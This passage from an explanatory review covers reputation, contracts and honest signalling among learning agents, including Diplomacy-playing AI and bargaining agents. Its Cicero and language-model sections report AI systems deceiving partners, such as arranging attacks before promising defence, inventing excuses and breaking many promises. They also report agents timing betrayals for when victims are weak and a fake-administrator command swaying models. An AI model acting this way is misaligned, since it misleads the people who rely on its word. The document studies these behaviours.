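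Suppose b is 5.5, an arrangement costs 1 point, and observers make mistakes 1% of the time. Players who keep their promises have a reputation of 99%, and fakers have a reputation of 1%. Two observant upholders make an arrangement in 98% of their meetings and earn 3.5 points each when they do, for an average of 3.43 per meeting. An observant upholder almost never makes an arrangement with a faker, so it loses only 0.02 points on average. A naive upholder, which offers to commit every time, loses an average of 1.98 points to an observant faker, while the faker gains 4.46.

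### Why private opinions do less damage

Under the leading eight reputation rules, Dana's one mistake about Ann put her at odds with the rest of the group, because the others thought Ann deserved help.

Under Krellner and Han's rule, a similar mistake does less harm. Suppose Dana wrongly thinks that Ann broke a promise to Ben, so she declines to make an arrangement with Ann. Both then defect and miss one chance to cooperate, but nobody thinks worse of either because neither had promised anything. The next time Ann keeps a promise and Dana observes it correctly, Dana's opinion of Ann recovers.

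Observers now need to know only whether Ann and Dana had an arrangement and what each did, so they no longer have to agree on whether Ann deserved a refusal.

This is also why the promise has to be mutual. If observers judged players who promised without getting a promise in return, a partner could avoid judgement by never promising, and others would have little reason to commit to such a partner. If one player's promise exposed both players to judgement, anyone could promise and force a distrustful partner to either cooperate with a likely faker or get a bad reputation.

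### Upholders, naive cooperators and fakers

When both players in an arrangement cooperate, each gets b − 1 − a points, where a is the arrangement cost, so keeping promises can leave them better off only if b − 1 is greater than a. Krellner and Han simulated populations of 100 in which nobody committed or cooperated at first. In their standard setting, players cooperated more than 70% of the time over almost the whole range where b − 1 exceeded a. Cooperation was lower when observers made frequent mistakes, new strategies appeared rarely, or payoffs had only a weak effect on which strategies spread.

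At b = 5.5 and an arrangement cost of 1, observant upholders were the most common type, but they did not remain dominant. Krellner and Han calculated the probability that a single player with a new strategy would take over a population that used another. This probability would have been 1% if the two strategies had earned the same payoff.

- One observant upholder had a 97% chance of taking over a population of defectors.
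- One naive upholder had a 3.5% chance of taking over a population of observant upholders.
- One observant faker had an 87% chance of taking over a population of naive upholders.

Observant upholders could then replace the fakers, and the cycle started again. But the naive players usually spread too slowly to replace every observant upholder, and the few upholders left sometimes seemed to stop the fakers from taking over completely.

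Naive upholders have a small advantage among honest players because they never refuse an arrangement by mistake. In a population of observant upholders, this advantage is about 0.035 points per meeting when the benefit b is 5.5 and 0.074 when b is 9.5. The same increase in b raises the chance that one naive upholder takes over the population from 3.5% to about 7%. A very high benefit therefore leads to more naive players, who give fakers more partners to exploit, and overall cooperation falls.

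A higher arrangement cost can reduce this problem. Krellner and Han suggest that people might benefit from spending extra on an arrangement, for example by holding an extravagant wedding. But players in the model couldn't choose how much to spend, so it is unclear whether those who spent more would lose out to those who spent less.

The observant upholder keeps its promises in arrangements because a good reputation brings further arrangements. It defects against anyone who hasn't promised to cooperate.

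### When observers are wrong about who promised

Krellner and Han assumed that everyone always knows which pairs have an arrangement, although observers can misperceive what a player did. They expect mistakes about who has an arrangement to reduce cooperation, but did not test how much.

An observer that doesn't notice an arrangement ignores what happens in it, so a faker can break a promise without losing that observer's trust. An observer harms honest players when it imagines an arrangement that didn't exist. For example, if Dana and Ann decline to commit and both defect, Carl may think each has broken a promise.

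How far this distrust spreads depends on the initial level of trust. Suppose a large population contains only observant upholders, and observers are wrong 20% of the time about whether a pair had an arrangement but make no other mistakes. If most opinions are good, most pairs make arrangements and keep them, so there are few refusals to misread. But refusals are common if most opinions are bad, and observers treat a fifth of those refusals as broken promises.

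Under random pairing, the model's rules imply that trust recovers if more than a third of initial opinions are good and collapses otherwise. With a 10% error rate, the threshold falls to an eighth. With an error rate above one third, even a little distrust keeps spreading. Small errors about who promised may therefore do little harm to a group whose members already trust one another, but can prevent a distrustful group from starting to cooperate. Krellner and Han's players all started with good opinions of one another.

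A promise made in private is the extreme case, because observers who don't know about it can't hold anyone to it. Krellner and Han suggest this could explain why people make some promises, such as wedding vows, in public.

### Contracts that agents cannot break

Outside enforcement can remove the need for reputation. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let reinforcement learners agree to contracts before they play. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between them, and the second agent accepts or rejects it. If the second agent accepts, the transfers happen automatically.

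One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with a transfer of 1.5 points from a defector to a cooperator. With the payoffs used here, the contract produces this game:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns half a point more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. The contracts in CoopEval worked in the same way. Christoffersen and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the agents have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the highest possible joint payoff. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player relies on a threat or promise that it would not want to carry out when the time came.)

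The proof doesn't guarantee a fair division, because only one agent makes proposals and it can take the whole gain. Without a contract, each agent in the example earns 1 point. The proposer could add a fixed fee of almost 1 point, which its partner owes regardless of how either agent plays. The fee doesn't change which move is better, so both would still follow the contract and cooperate. The partner would do better to accept, since it would end up with slightly more than 1 point, while the proposer would earn almost 3.

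Somebody also has to write the contracts and detect when a transfer is due. Christoffersen and colleagues designed the available contracts by hand in their experiments. Rewards are at least easier to specify than behaviour. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that a contract dictating actions may need terms for every combination of actions in every situation.

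These contracts can lead agents that care only about their own reward to cooperate, and the agents enter them voluntarily. But no agent can break one. An agent that defects and loses 1.5 points has still complied, because the contract allows defection with that penalty. Unlike a promise, which leaves the speaker free to gain by breaking it, the contract removes that gain before the agents choose.

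To test whether the agents had also learned to keep their word, an experimenter would have to let them make the same agreement and then switch off the transfers. Defecting against a cooperator would again earn 3 points instead of 1.5, so an agent still learning from its own reward would have the same incentive to defect as before.

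## Punishing broken agreements in the game of Diplomacy

When nothing enforces an agreement, players can still punish whoever breaks it. Researchers have studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each running a European power on the eve of the First World War, fight over provinces called supply centres. A player wins by controlling more than half of them. Each turn, players negotiate privately and then all reveal their orders at once. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give the example of two armies of equal strength that both try to enter Paris. Neither gets in unless another unit, which may belong to a different player, supports it. Players therefore need one another's help, but the rules let them promise support and then attack instead.

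### Contracts about the next turn

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that played Diplomacy without communicating. The agents had imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Each had a policy for choosing its orders and a value function for estimating each player's chance of winning from a given position.

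The researchers then let pairs of agents make contracts about the next turn. A contract between agents i and j consists of two sets, Rᵢ and Rⱼ, of actions that each may take. Agent i breaks the contract if it takes an action outside Rᵢ. To keep it, the agent sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total. Suppose an agent would attack its neighbour 50% of the time, stay put 30% of the time and move elsewhere 20% of the time. If a contract rules out the attack, the agent stays put 60% of the time and moves elsewhere 40% of the time.

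Kramár and colleagues tested two procedures for reaching contracts. In one, the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract is peace, which forbids each side to move into a province the other occupies, take the other's supply centres or help anyone else do either. An agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it estimates that this would raise its chance of winning. The contract takes effect only if both agents propose it.

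Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes every order that two players will give in the next turn. Each agent can offer one contract to every other player, then picks one from all those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they pick the same contract. Since every offer competes with others, a lopsided one will probably fail. The agents therefore look for contracts with a high Nash bargaining score, which multiplies the two players' gains over what each could expect without the deal. A contract that raises one player's chance of winning by 8 percentage points and the other's by 1 scores 8, while one that raises both by 4 scores 16.

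When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated won more often than silent agents. Across 10,000 games for each mix of players, they won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal.

### Deviators and two defences against them

The researchers then allowed some agents to break their contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to contracts like any other negotiator but chooses its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever its best move overall gives it a higher estimated chance of winning than the best move the contract permits. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as negotiators that always kept their word.

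One defence is to stop dealing with an agent that has broken a contract. Binary Negotiators do this for the rest of the game. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the deviator lose. Once agent j has broken a contract with agent i, agent i chooses the orders that maximise

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning and α sets how much agent i cares about hurting agent j. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose one move would give the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while a second would give them 18% and 22%. The first scores −10 and the second −4, so the agent picks the second. It gives up 2 points of its own chance of winning to take 8 from the deviator.

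Conditional Deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents when the Sanctioning Agents outnumbered them. Refusing further deals, as Binary Negotiators did, was a weaker defence. It reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but deviators could still keep an advantage when few of the other players were Binary Negotiators.

### A deviator that waits

Conditional Deviators break contracts for even a slight gain, which turns Sanctioning Agents against them early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator that picks its moment. On each turn it calculates two quantities:

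- **The gain from a breach, φ.** This is its estimated chance of winning with its best move minus its chance with the best move its contracts allow.
- **The opponents' remaining strength, ψ.** This is the smaller of two numbers: the chance of winning that its strongest contract partner would have after the breach, and the combined chance of all the remaining players.

The second number in ψ covers the case where the strongest partner is also the main rival. Suppose that after a breach the deviator would have a 60% chance of winning, its partner 35% and everyone else 5%. The partner already has good reason to attack the deviator, so provoking it adds little risk, and ψ is only 5%.

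The Learned Deviator keeps all its contracts until the first turn on which φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying a grid of combinations, each in more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents. The best combinations gave these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
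| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it only broke contracts when it was in a good position to do so. Its overall advantage was only 1.7%. If every game has one winner, its win rate was about a quarter of a percentage point higher than each Sanctioning Agent's.

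These results are good evidence that agents can learn to keep promises because doing so helps them win. Against partners that never retaliated, an agent that broke contracts whenever this helped it won two to three times as often as its partners. Against partners that retaliated, agents following the best rule the researchers found kept almost every contract. The rule gives promises no value in themselves and allows a breach as soon as the victims are too weak to respond, which matters when agents have unequal power. Kramár and colleagues describe the resulting communication as almost entirely truthful, though they measured whether agents kept their promises. Their agents decide whether to break a contract only after agreeing to it, so they are not lying about their plans when they agree.

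The results are also evidence against a stable norm. A single Learned Deviator does slightly better than the six Sanctioning Agents around it, so a population of Sanctioning Agents cannot fully resist invasion by Learned Deviators. The researchers call this a near-equilibrium and contrast it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be fully stable.

The agents' policies and value functions also stayed fixed throughout the experiments, and the researchers wrote the sanctioning rule. The experiments therefore show what punishment does once agents are disposed to punish, but not that agents pursuing their own reward would learn to do it. Broken agreements were also easier to detect than usual, because each contract listed the permitted actions and everyone could see the orders.

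### Who pays to punish

In the example above, the Sanctioning Agent gave up 2 percentage points of its chance of winning. If all seven players' chances add up to 100%, the five bystanders gained 10 points between them without doing anything, so each player would prefer somebody else to do the punishing. A player that keeps its agreements but leaves punishment to others is a second-order free-rider, and if everyone does this, nobody punishes breaches.

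The Sanctioning Agents avoid this problem only because their α is high enough. An agent that cared only about winning would set α to 0 and choose the first move, which leaves the deviator unharmed. In the example, any α below 0.25 gives the same result. Kramár and colleagues accept that agents still learning from their own reward might stop punishing when it reduces that reward too much, particularly if many others are breaking agreements.

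Punishment that deters deviation rarely has to be carried out. Against a Learned Deviator that honours 99.8% of its contracts, Sanctioning Agents almost never have to give anything up to punish it. But while nobody breaks a contract, agents that would never punish do just as well as agents that would. Agents that never punish can therefore become common by chance, much as unconditional cooperators can replace tit-for-tat players, and deviators can then exploit them.

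Punishing agents that fail to punish leaves the same problem, because some agent must bear the burden of that punishment too. Cutting off a deviator is less of a burden, because the victim loses only future deals with a partner it cannot trust, but results from the Binary Negotiators show that this protects less well.

Kramár and colleagues suggest playing several games against the same opponents, so that an agent that puts itself at a disadvantage by punishing a broken promise in one game can benefit from better-kept promises in the next. They also suggest reputation systems and courts. A court relieves the victim of the burden of punishing, though somebody has to fund it, and if compensation is agreed in advance, the victim can even gain by claiming it. They tested none of these ideas in Diplomacy.

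### How Cicero matched its messages to its moves

Kramár and colleagues' agents exchanged formal contracts. Cicero, a program that Meta released in 2022, negotiated with people in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they tied its messages to its plans:

1. A planning module predicted what every player would do and chose Cicero's orders for the current turn. It also chose orders for the player Cicero was writing to, picking those that would help Cicero most among the ones that player might plausibly give. The two sets of orders together formed an "intent".
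2. A language model wrote a message to fit the intent.
3. Filters then rejected messages that contradicted the intent, made no sense or seemed likely to hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the last version.

To train the language model, the researchers needed to label each message in 40,408 human games with the orders it was about. Players lie and change their plans, so the orders they went on to give were not reliable labels. The researchers instead trained a separate model to infer orders from conversations, using only cases in which an automated lie detector classified the player as truthful, and used that model's inferences as the labels.

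Cicero played 40 online games against people who did not know they were facing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, said that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie.

Cicero did not learn honesty on its own. Its designers weighed lying against the trust it would lose and built their conclusion into the program. Cicero could not make this comparison itself because, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, it did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the course of a game.

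### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023) after reviewing transcripts of its games. Playing France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. Another time, after ten minutes offline, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

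*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that every message matched what Cicero planned at the time, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". If so, Cicero broke its promise about the demilitarised zone but did not lie. Park and colleagues point out that this cannot explain the North Sea, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it made the promise.

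Cicero's design suggests how it could have sent such a promise. The planning module supplied Cicero's intended orders only for the current turn. Intended orders for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about the future might not have reflected any plan. In a test, the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the messages it should have rejected. Comparing messages with planned moves also could not catch the lie about the girlfriend, because that lie was not about moves.

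The two sides also used different standards. Park and colleagues say a system deceives when it systematically produces false beliefs to serve some aim other than the truth, whatever it intended. If honesty means that an agent's words match its plans, Cicero was honest about most of its current moves and much less dependable about everything else.

Cicero could also mislead people by saying nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of this by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the Cicero team. When Cicero was about to betray a player, any honest message would have given the attack away, so the filters rejected every candidate message and Cicero went silent. If it still planned to work with a player it had just annoyed, it would often claim on the next turn that it hadn't seen their message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from human players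 in its training data. The excuse worked surprisingly well, provided Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person.

### Cicero against people who knew

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. This time the people knew they were playing against a program. They labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked any message they received that they believed was a lie. The researchers also used software to find cases where a player committed to a move in a message and then made a different one.

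| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% |
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 0.76% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke promises about half as often as people did. The percentages are shares of all messages, many of which contained no promise, so they do not measure the share of promises that were broken. Only about half of the messages the software flagged were real breaches, and it could not recognise a breach of a general promise such as an alliance.

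Despite Cicero's better record, people suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Honesty can benefit an agent through its reputation only if others recognise it, and these players were poor judges, catching only five of the 45 lies that people told one another. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) addresses part of this problem by using Cicero's estimates of who is winning to warn players about offers that are too good to be true.

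People also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. That would fit the results with Sanctioning Agents, although people may simply feel less bad about lying to a machine.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games mainly because it was good at planning moves, so its record is little evidence of whether honesty helps an agent win. In separate games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

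### Ordinary language models at the board

Cicero needed special training, but general-purpose language models can now play the full game from a written description of the board. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four such models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the promises in a model's messages, and another checked them against that model's next orders. The models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. The table shows how often they broke each kind of promise.

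| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi-K2 promised to join attacks far more often than the other models, but this explains little of its high overall rate of broken promises. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

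Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that restrict their choices. Models that kept promises only when it served their goals would show this pattern, but so would models that played badly. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas supporting another unit requires a correctly written order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these apparent betrayals were probably mistakes. The judging was also only moderately consistent, with 84% agreement in a check on 50 messages.

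Negotiation may also hold strong players back. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a lead that could be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports a similar drop for o1, an earlier OpenAI model, which ended with far fewer supply centres when it could negotiate. Neither result shows whether the models were keeping promises or were distracted by the conversation.

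Language models may also be easier to talk out of a punishment than Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents, which could not be won over because a single breach changed their goal for the rest of the game. In another of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, every other power began as Turkey's enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A command from a fake administrator succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and improved relations more than twice as much. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, so other models might be harder to sway.

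## Truthful reports about private information

When an agent announces its next move, others can soon see whether it told the truth, but they may never discover a false report about private information. Suppose a seller would accept $1.20 for a bag of rice but tells the buyer that she paid $1.90 for it. If they settle on $2, the buyer never learns that she would have accepted $1.20. Similarly, a ruler who understates a shared harvest may be the only person who has counted it. Retaliation and reputation work only if somebody notices the offence, so they protect less well against lies of this kind than against broken promises.

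A report also has to mean something before it can be false. People and language models already share a language, but simpler learning agents start with signals that mean nothing.

### How signals acquire meaning

The philosopher David Lewis described the standard model in 1969. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The sender gains nothing by lying, because both players always earn the same amount. Lewis used the term "signalling system" for an arrangement in which the receiver always chooses the right act.

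Replicator dynamics can produce a shared code from a small majority that arose by chance. In an example with two equally likely states and two signals, A and B, 55% of senders start by using A for state 1 and B for state 2, while the rest do the opposite. Likewise, 55% of receivers start by interpreting the signals in the first way. Senders in the majority then succeed 55% of the time and the others 45%. The majority grows to 60% in the next generation, then to 69%, 83%, 96% and 99.8%, and the majority among receivers grows equally. If the initial majority had favoured the opposite code, A would have come to mean state 2.

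A single sender and receiver can reach the same result by simple reinforcement. The sender keeps an urn for each state, filled with balls marked A or B, and draws a ball to choose its signal. The receiver keeps an urn for each signal and draws a ball to choose its act. After a success, each returns its ball and adds another like it. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, reports that with two states this procedure always approaches a signalling system.

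Brian Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty". He quotes the claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* and asks how far it generalises. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes two ways a population can get stuck, one of which arises when some states are much more common than others. If state 2 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that always chooses act 2 is right 90% of the time while ignoring the signals. The sender then has no reason to match its signals to the states.

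The other can arise with three or more states, even if they are equally likely:

| State | Signal | Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1 | Right |
| 2 | A | 3 | Wrong |
| 3 | A | 3 | Right |

Nobody uses signal B, and receivers would respond to it with act 3. A sender therefore gains nothing by starting to use B for state 2, and neither does a receiver that starts answering B with act 2. The players would have to make both changes together to do better, so they can remain at a success rate of two thirds.

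Agents can fail to inform each other even when neither has any reason to deceive. This happens often in simulations of simple reinforcement. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports that about 9% of runs fail to reach a signalling system with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight. Random mutation sometimes helps a population escape this failure. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, proves that a different reinforcement rule always reaches perfect signalling, however many states there are.

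### When the sender wants to exaggerate

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a sender can communicate when its interests differ from the receiver's. Suppose a mechanic inspects a car and finds that it needs an amount of work x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner cannot judge this and chooses an amount y to pay for. The owner wants y to equal x, while the mechanic wants slightly more, x + b. Their payoffs are

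owner: −(y − x)²

mechanic: −(y − x − b)²

Let the bias b be 0.05. If the owner believed exact reports, a mechanic who found 0.50 would report 0.55. An owner who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the mechanic would report 0.60, and so on. The mechanic can therefore stay truthful only by giving vague reports.

Suppose the mechanic says only which of several intervals x falls into, and the owner pays for the amount at the middle of that interval. At a cut point a between two intervals, the mechanic must be indifferent between the two midpoints. Otherwise she would misreport some values of x close to the cut. Her preferred amount, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints. If the lower interval has length l and the upper one length u, the midpoints are a − l/2 and a + u/2, and the point halfway between them is a + (u − l)/4. Setting this equal to a + b gives

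u = l + 4b

With b = 1/20, each interval must be 0.2 longer than the one below it. Three intervals have lengths l, l + 0.2 and l + 0.4, which add up to 1 when l is about 0.13.

| Mechanic's report | Work needed | Owner pays for |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Some | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| A lot | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A mechanic who finds 0.40 wants the owner to pay for 0.45. Reporting "some" gets her 0.15 less than she wants, but "a lot" would get her 0.28 more, so she tells the truth. Four intervals are impossible because the last three would have to be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 longer than the first, and those extra lengths alone add up to more than 1.

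The owner's average squared error is 0.016 with these three reports, compared with 0.083 if the mechanic said nothing. Both would do better if the mechanic reported x exactly and the owner believed her. The mechanic's average loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025. She cannot get that result because, if the owner believed her reports, she would gain by exaggerating.

The model also has an equilibrium called babbling, in which the mechanic's words are unrelated to x and the owner always pays for 0.5. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the owner ignores what the mechanic says and her words carry no information. Babbling is an equilibrium for any bias b, and the only one when b is at least 1/4. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the counterpart of babbling in reinforcement learning is a communication channel that the agents ignore.

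### A sender that learns from reward

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) put a Q-learner in the mechanic's role. The receiver always knew the learner's current policy and made the best response to it. When the two had the same interests, the learner moved away from babbling. If it happened to send one message slightly more often in some state, the receiver's response to that message moved slightly towards that state. The message then earned the learner a higher payoff in that state, so the learner used it more. In 1,000 runs with 21 states, the learner always ended up conveying at least 98% of the information that mattered for payoffs.

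The learner's messages never became fully informative, even when they started out that way. The learner sometimes sends random messages to explore, so the receiver discounts what it hears and chooses something closer to the average. The learner then gains by exaggerating to offset the discount.

When the sender was biased, learning never converged. Calvano and colleagues prove that none of the Crawford–Sobel equilibria is stable for this learner if the bias is large enough to matter. In simulations with a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the sender used one message for all the highest states. In lower states, it kept learning to send the messages it used for slightly higher ones, and the receiver kept correcting for this. Both players earned more than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

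The sender's reports were dishonest but still informative, because the receiver kept track of how much the sender exaggerated. Few people could do this. Calvano and colleagues expect communication to be less informative if the receiver adapts more slowly than the sender.

### Making lies unprofitable

A signal can be credible if a liar loses more by sending it than an honest sender does. Suppose an employer pays 2 points to workers it believes are skilled and 1 point to everyone else. If workers only had to say they were skilled, everyone would say so. Now suppose the employer requires a certificate, and a skilled worker loses 0.5 points by earning it while an unskilled worker loses 1.5. A skilled worker ends up with 1.5 points with the certificate and 1 without it, so earning it is worthwhile. An unskilled worker would end up with only 0.5 points by earning it, so only skilled workers do,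 though each loses half a point to prove a true claim.

This is a version of Michael Spence's model of education. A population may not reach an honest signalling equilibrium even when one exists. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner found that Spence's fully honest equilibria are unlikely to emerge under replicator dynamics, and that mixtures in which the signal is only partly informative matter more. *Maynard Smith revisited* studies reinforcement learners in a biological version of the problem, in which an animal may signal that it needs food and a relative decides whether to give it any. The learners came to donate only when there was no signal, a rule that earlier work had often left out.

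A penalty for signaling doesn't encourage truthful reports if it is the same whatever the truth is. In one of Skyrms's examples, the sender always loses 0.3 points for sending one of the two signals, and the receiver always loses 0.1 for listening. A population that stays silent and ignores signals is then evolutionarily stable, even though sender and receiver have the same interests. If senders instead lose 0.3 only when they send a signal in the wrong state, they do best to send the right one even while nobody is listening, which gives receivers a reason to start listening. But a population can also settle on the reversed code, in which senders use each signal in the wrong state and lose 0.3 every time.

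Penalties for detected lies work like the compensation for broken agreements, except that detection is less certain. If a lie gains the liar 1 point and the victim discovers one lie in five, the penalty has to exceed 5 points to make lying unprofitable on average.

Verification makes lying impossible but leaves the sender free to say nothing. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, Grossman and Milgrom each developed models of this kind in 1981. Even silence can reveal what the sender knows. Suppose five sellers have goods worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its goods' value at no cost. If all stay silent, buyers pay the average, 3, so the sellers with goods worth 4 and 5 prove their value. Buyers now pay silent sellers only 2, so the seller with goods worth 3 does the same. The price paid to silent sellers falls to 1.5, the seller with goods worth 2 proves their value,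 and buyers can infer that the last seller's goods are worth 1. This process breaks down if buyers think a silent seller may have no proof.

### Building credibility in order to spend it

A sender can earn trust by repeatedly reporting accurately, even without proof or penalties. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a receiver who does not know the sender's motives and can judge them only by the sender's behaviour. Accurate reports make the sender more credible, which also makes a later lie more damaging. Sobel describes when a sender gains by telling such a lie and losing its reputation.

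An investor might think there is a 50% chance that her adviser shares her interests. A friendly adviser always tells the truth, and the investor expects a hostile one to do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, one accurate report raises her estimate that the adviser is friendly to 67%, a second to 80% and a third to 89%. A hostile adviser therefore has a reason to report accurately while little is at stake, so that she will act on its advice when the stakes are higher.

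Like a player deciding whether to break a promise, a hostile adviser weighs the gain from a lie against the future value of being trusted, but a lie may go undiscovered. If the adviser would lose 4 points by losing the investor's trust, and the investor discovers only a quarter of lies, the expected loss from a lie is 1 point, so the adviser gains on average from a lie worth 2 points. A long record of accurate reports about small matters is therefore weak evidence that a high-stakes report is accurate.

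*Persuasion for the long run* studies a sender who meets a new receiver each time and is trusted only because of a public record of past accuracy. If the record shows every past result, keeping the sender credible often requires wasteful punishments, even when receivers can check accuracy perfectly. Coarse summary statistics, which are common online, can avoid this waste.

### The first bargaining agents

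Researchers began testing these ideas on bargaining agents well before today's language models. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls, neither knowing what the items were worth to the other. They trained a small model to imitate the conversations, then trained it further to raise its own score and let it plan ahead by simulating how a conversation might continue.

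The resulting agents sometimes showed interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could give them up later. In one conversation, the agent valued only the two hats. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four books. When the human refused, it offered to take just the hats, and got the maximum of 10 points while the human got 6.

Nobody had designed this tactic. But Lewis and colleagues did not count how often the agents used it, and asking for a worthless book is misleading without being a false statement. The agents scored 8.3 to the imitation model's 4.2, but only 4.6 to people's 4.2, because their hard bargaining left 43% of their conversations with people without a deal.

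In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two reinforcement learners divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only how much it valued each item itself. The agents could send each other strings of symbols with no preset meaning, and these messages were nonbinding and unverifiable. In some versions, they could also see each other's proposed divisions, which became binding if accepted.

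| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The figures are shares of the highest possible joint reward. Selfish agents did no better with symbols than without them and mostly repeated a single symbol, much as in a babbling equilibrium. Prosocial agents, which were rewarded for the sum of both scores, used the symbols to communicate their values. A separate program reading their messages identified the second agent's values 81% of the time, compared with 25% for selfish agents and 20% by chance.

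Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The selfish agents in this game often value different items, so they share some interests, and Crawford and Sobel's model allows partial communication in such cases. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish lies. Cao and colleagues suspected that this partly explained why the selfish agents failed to communicate, and suggested that repeated play might help. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) mentions similar failures among selfish learners in social dilemmas.

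### Language models as buyers and sellers

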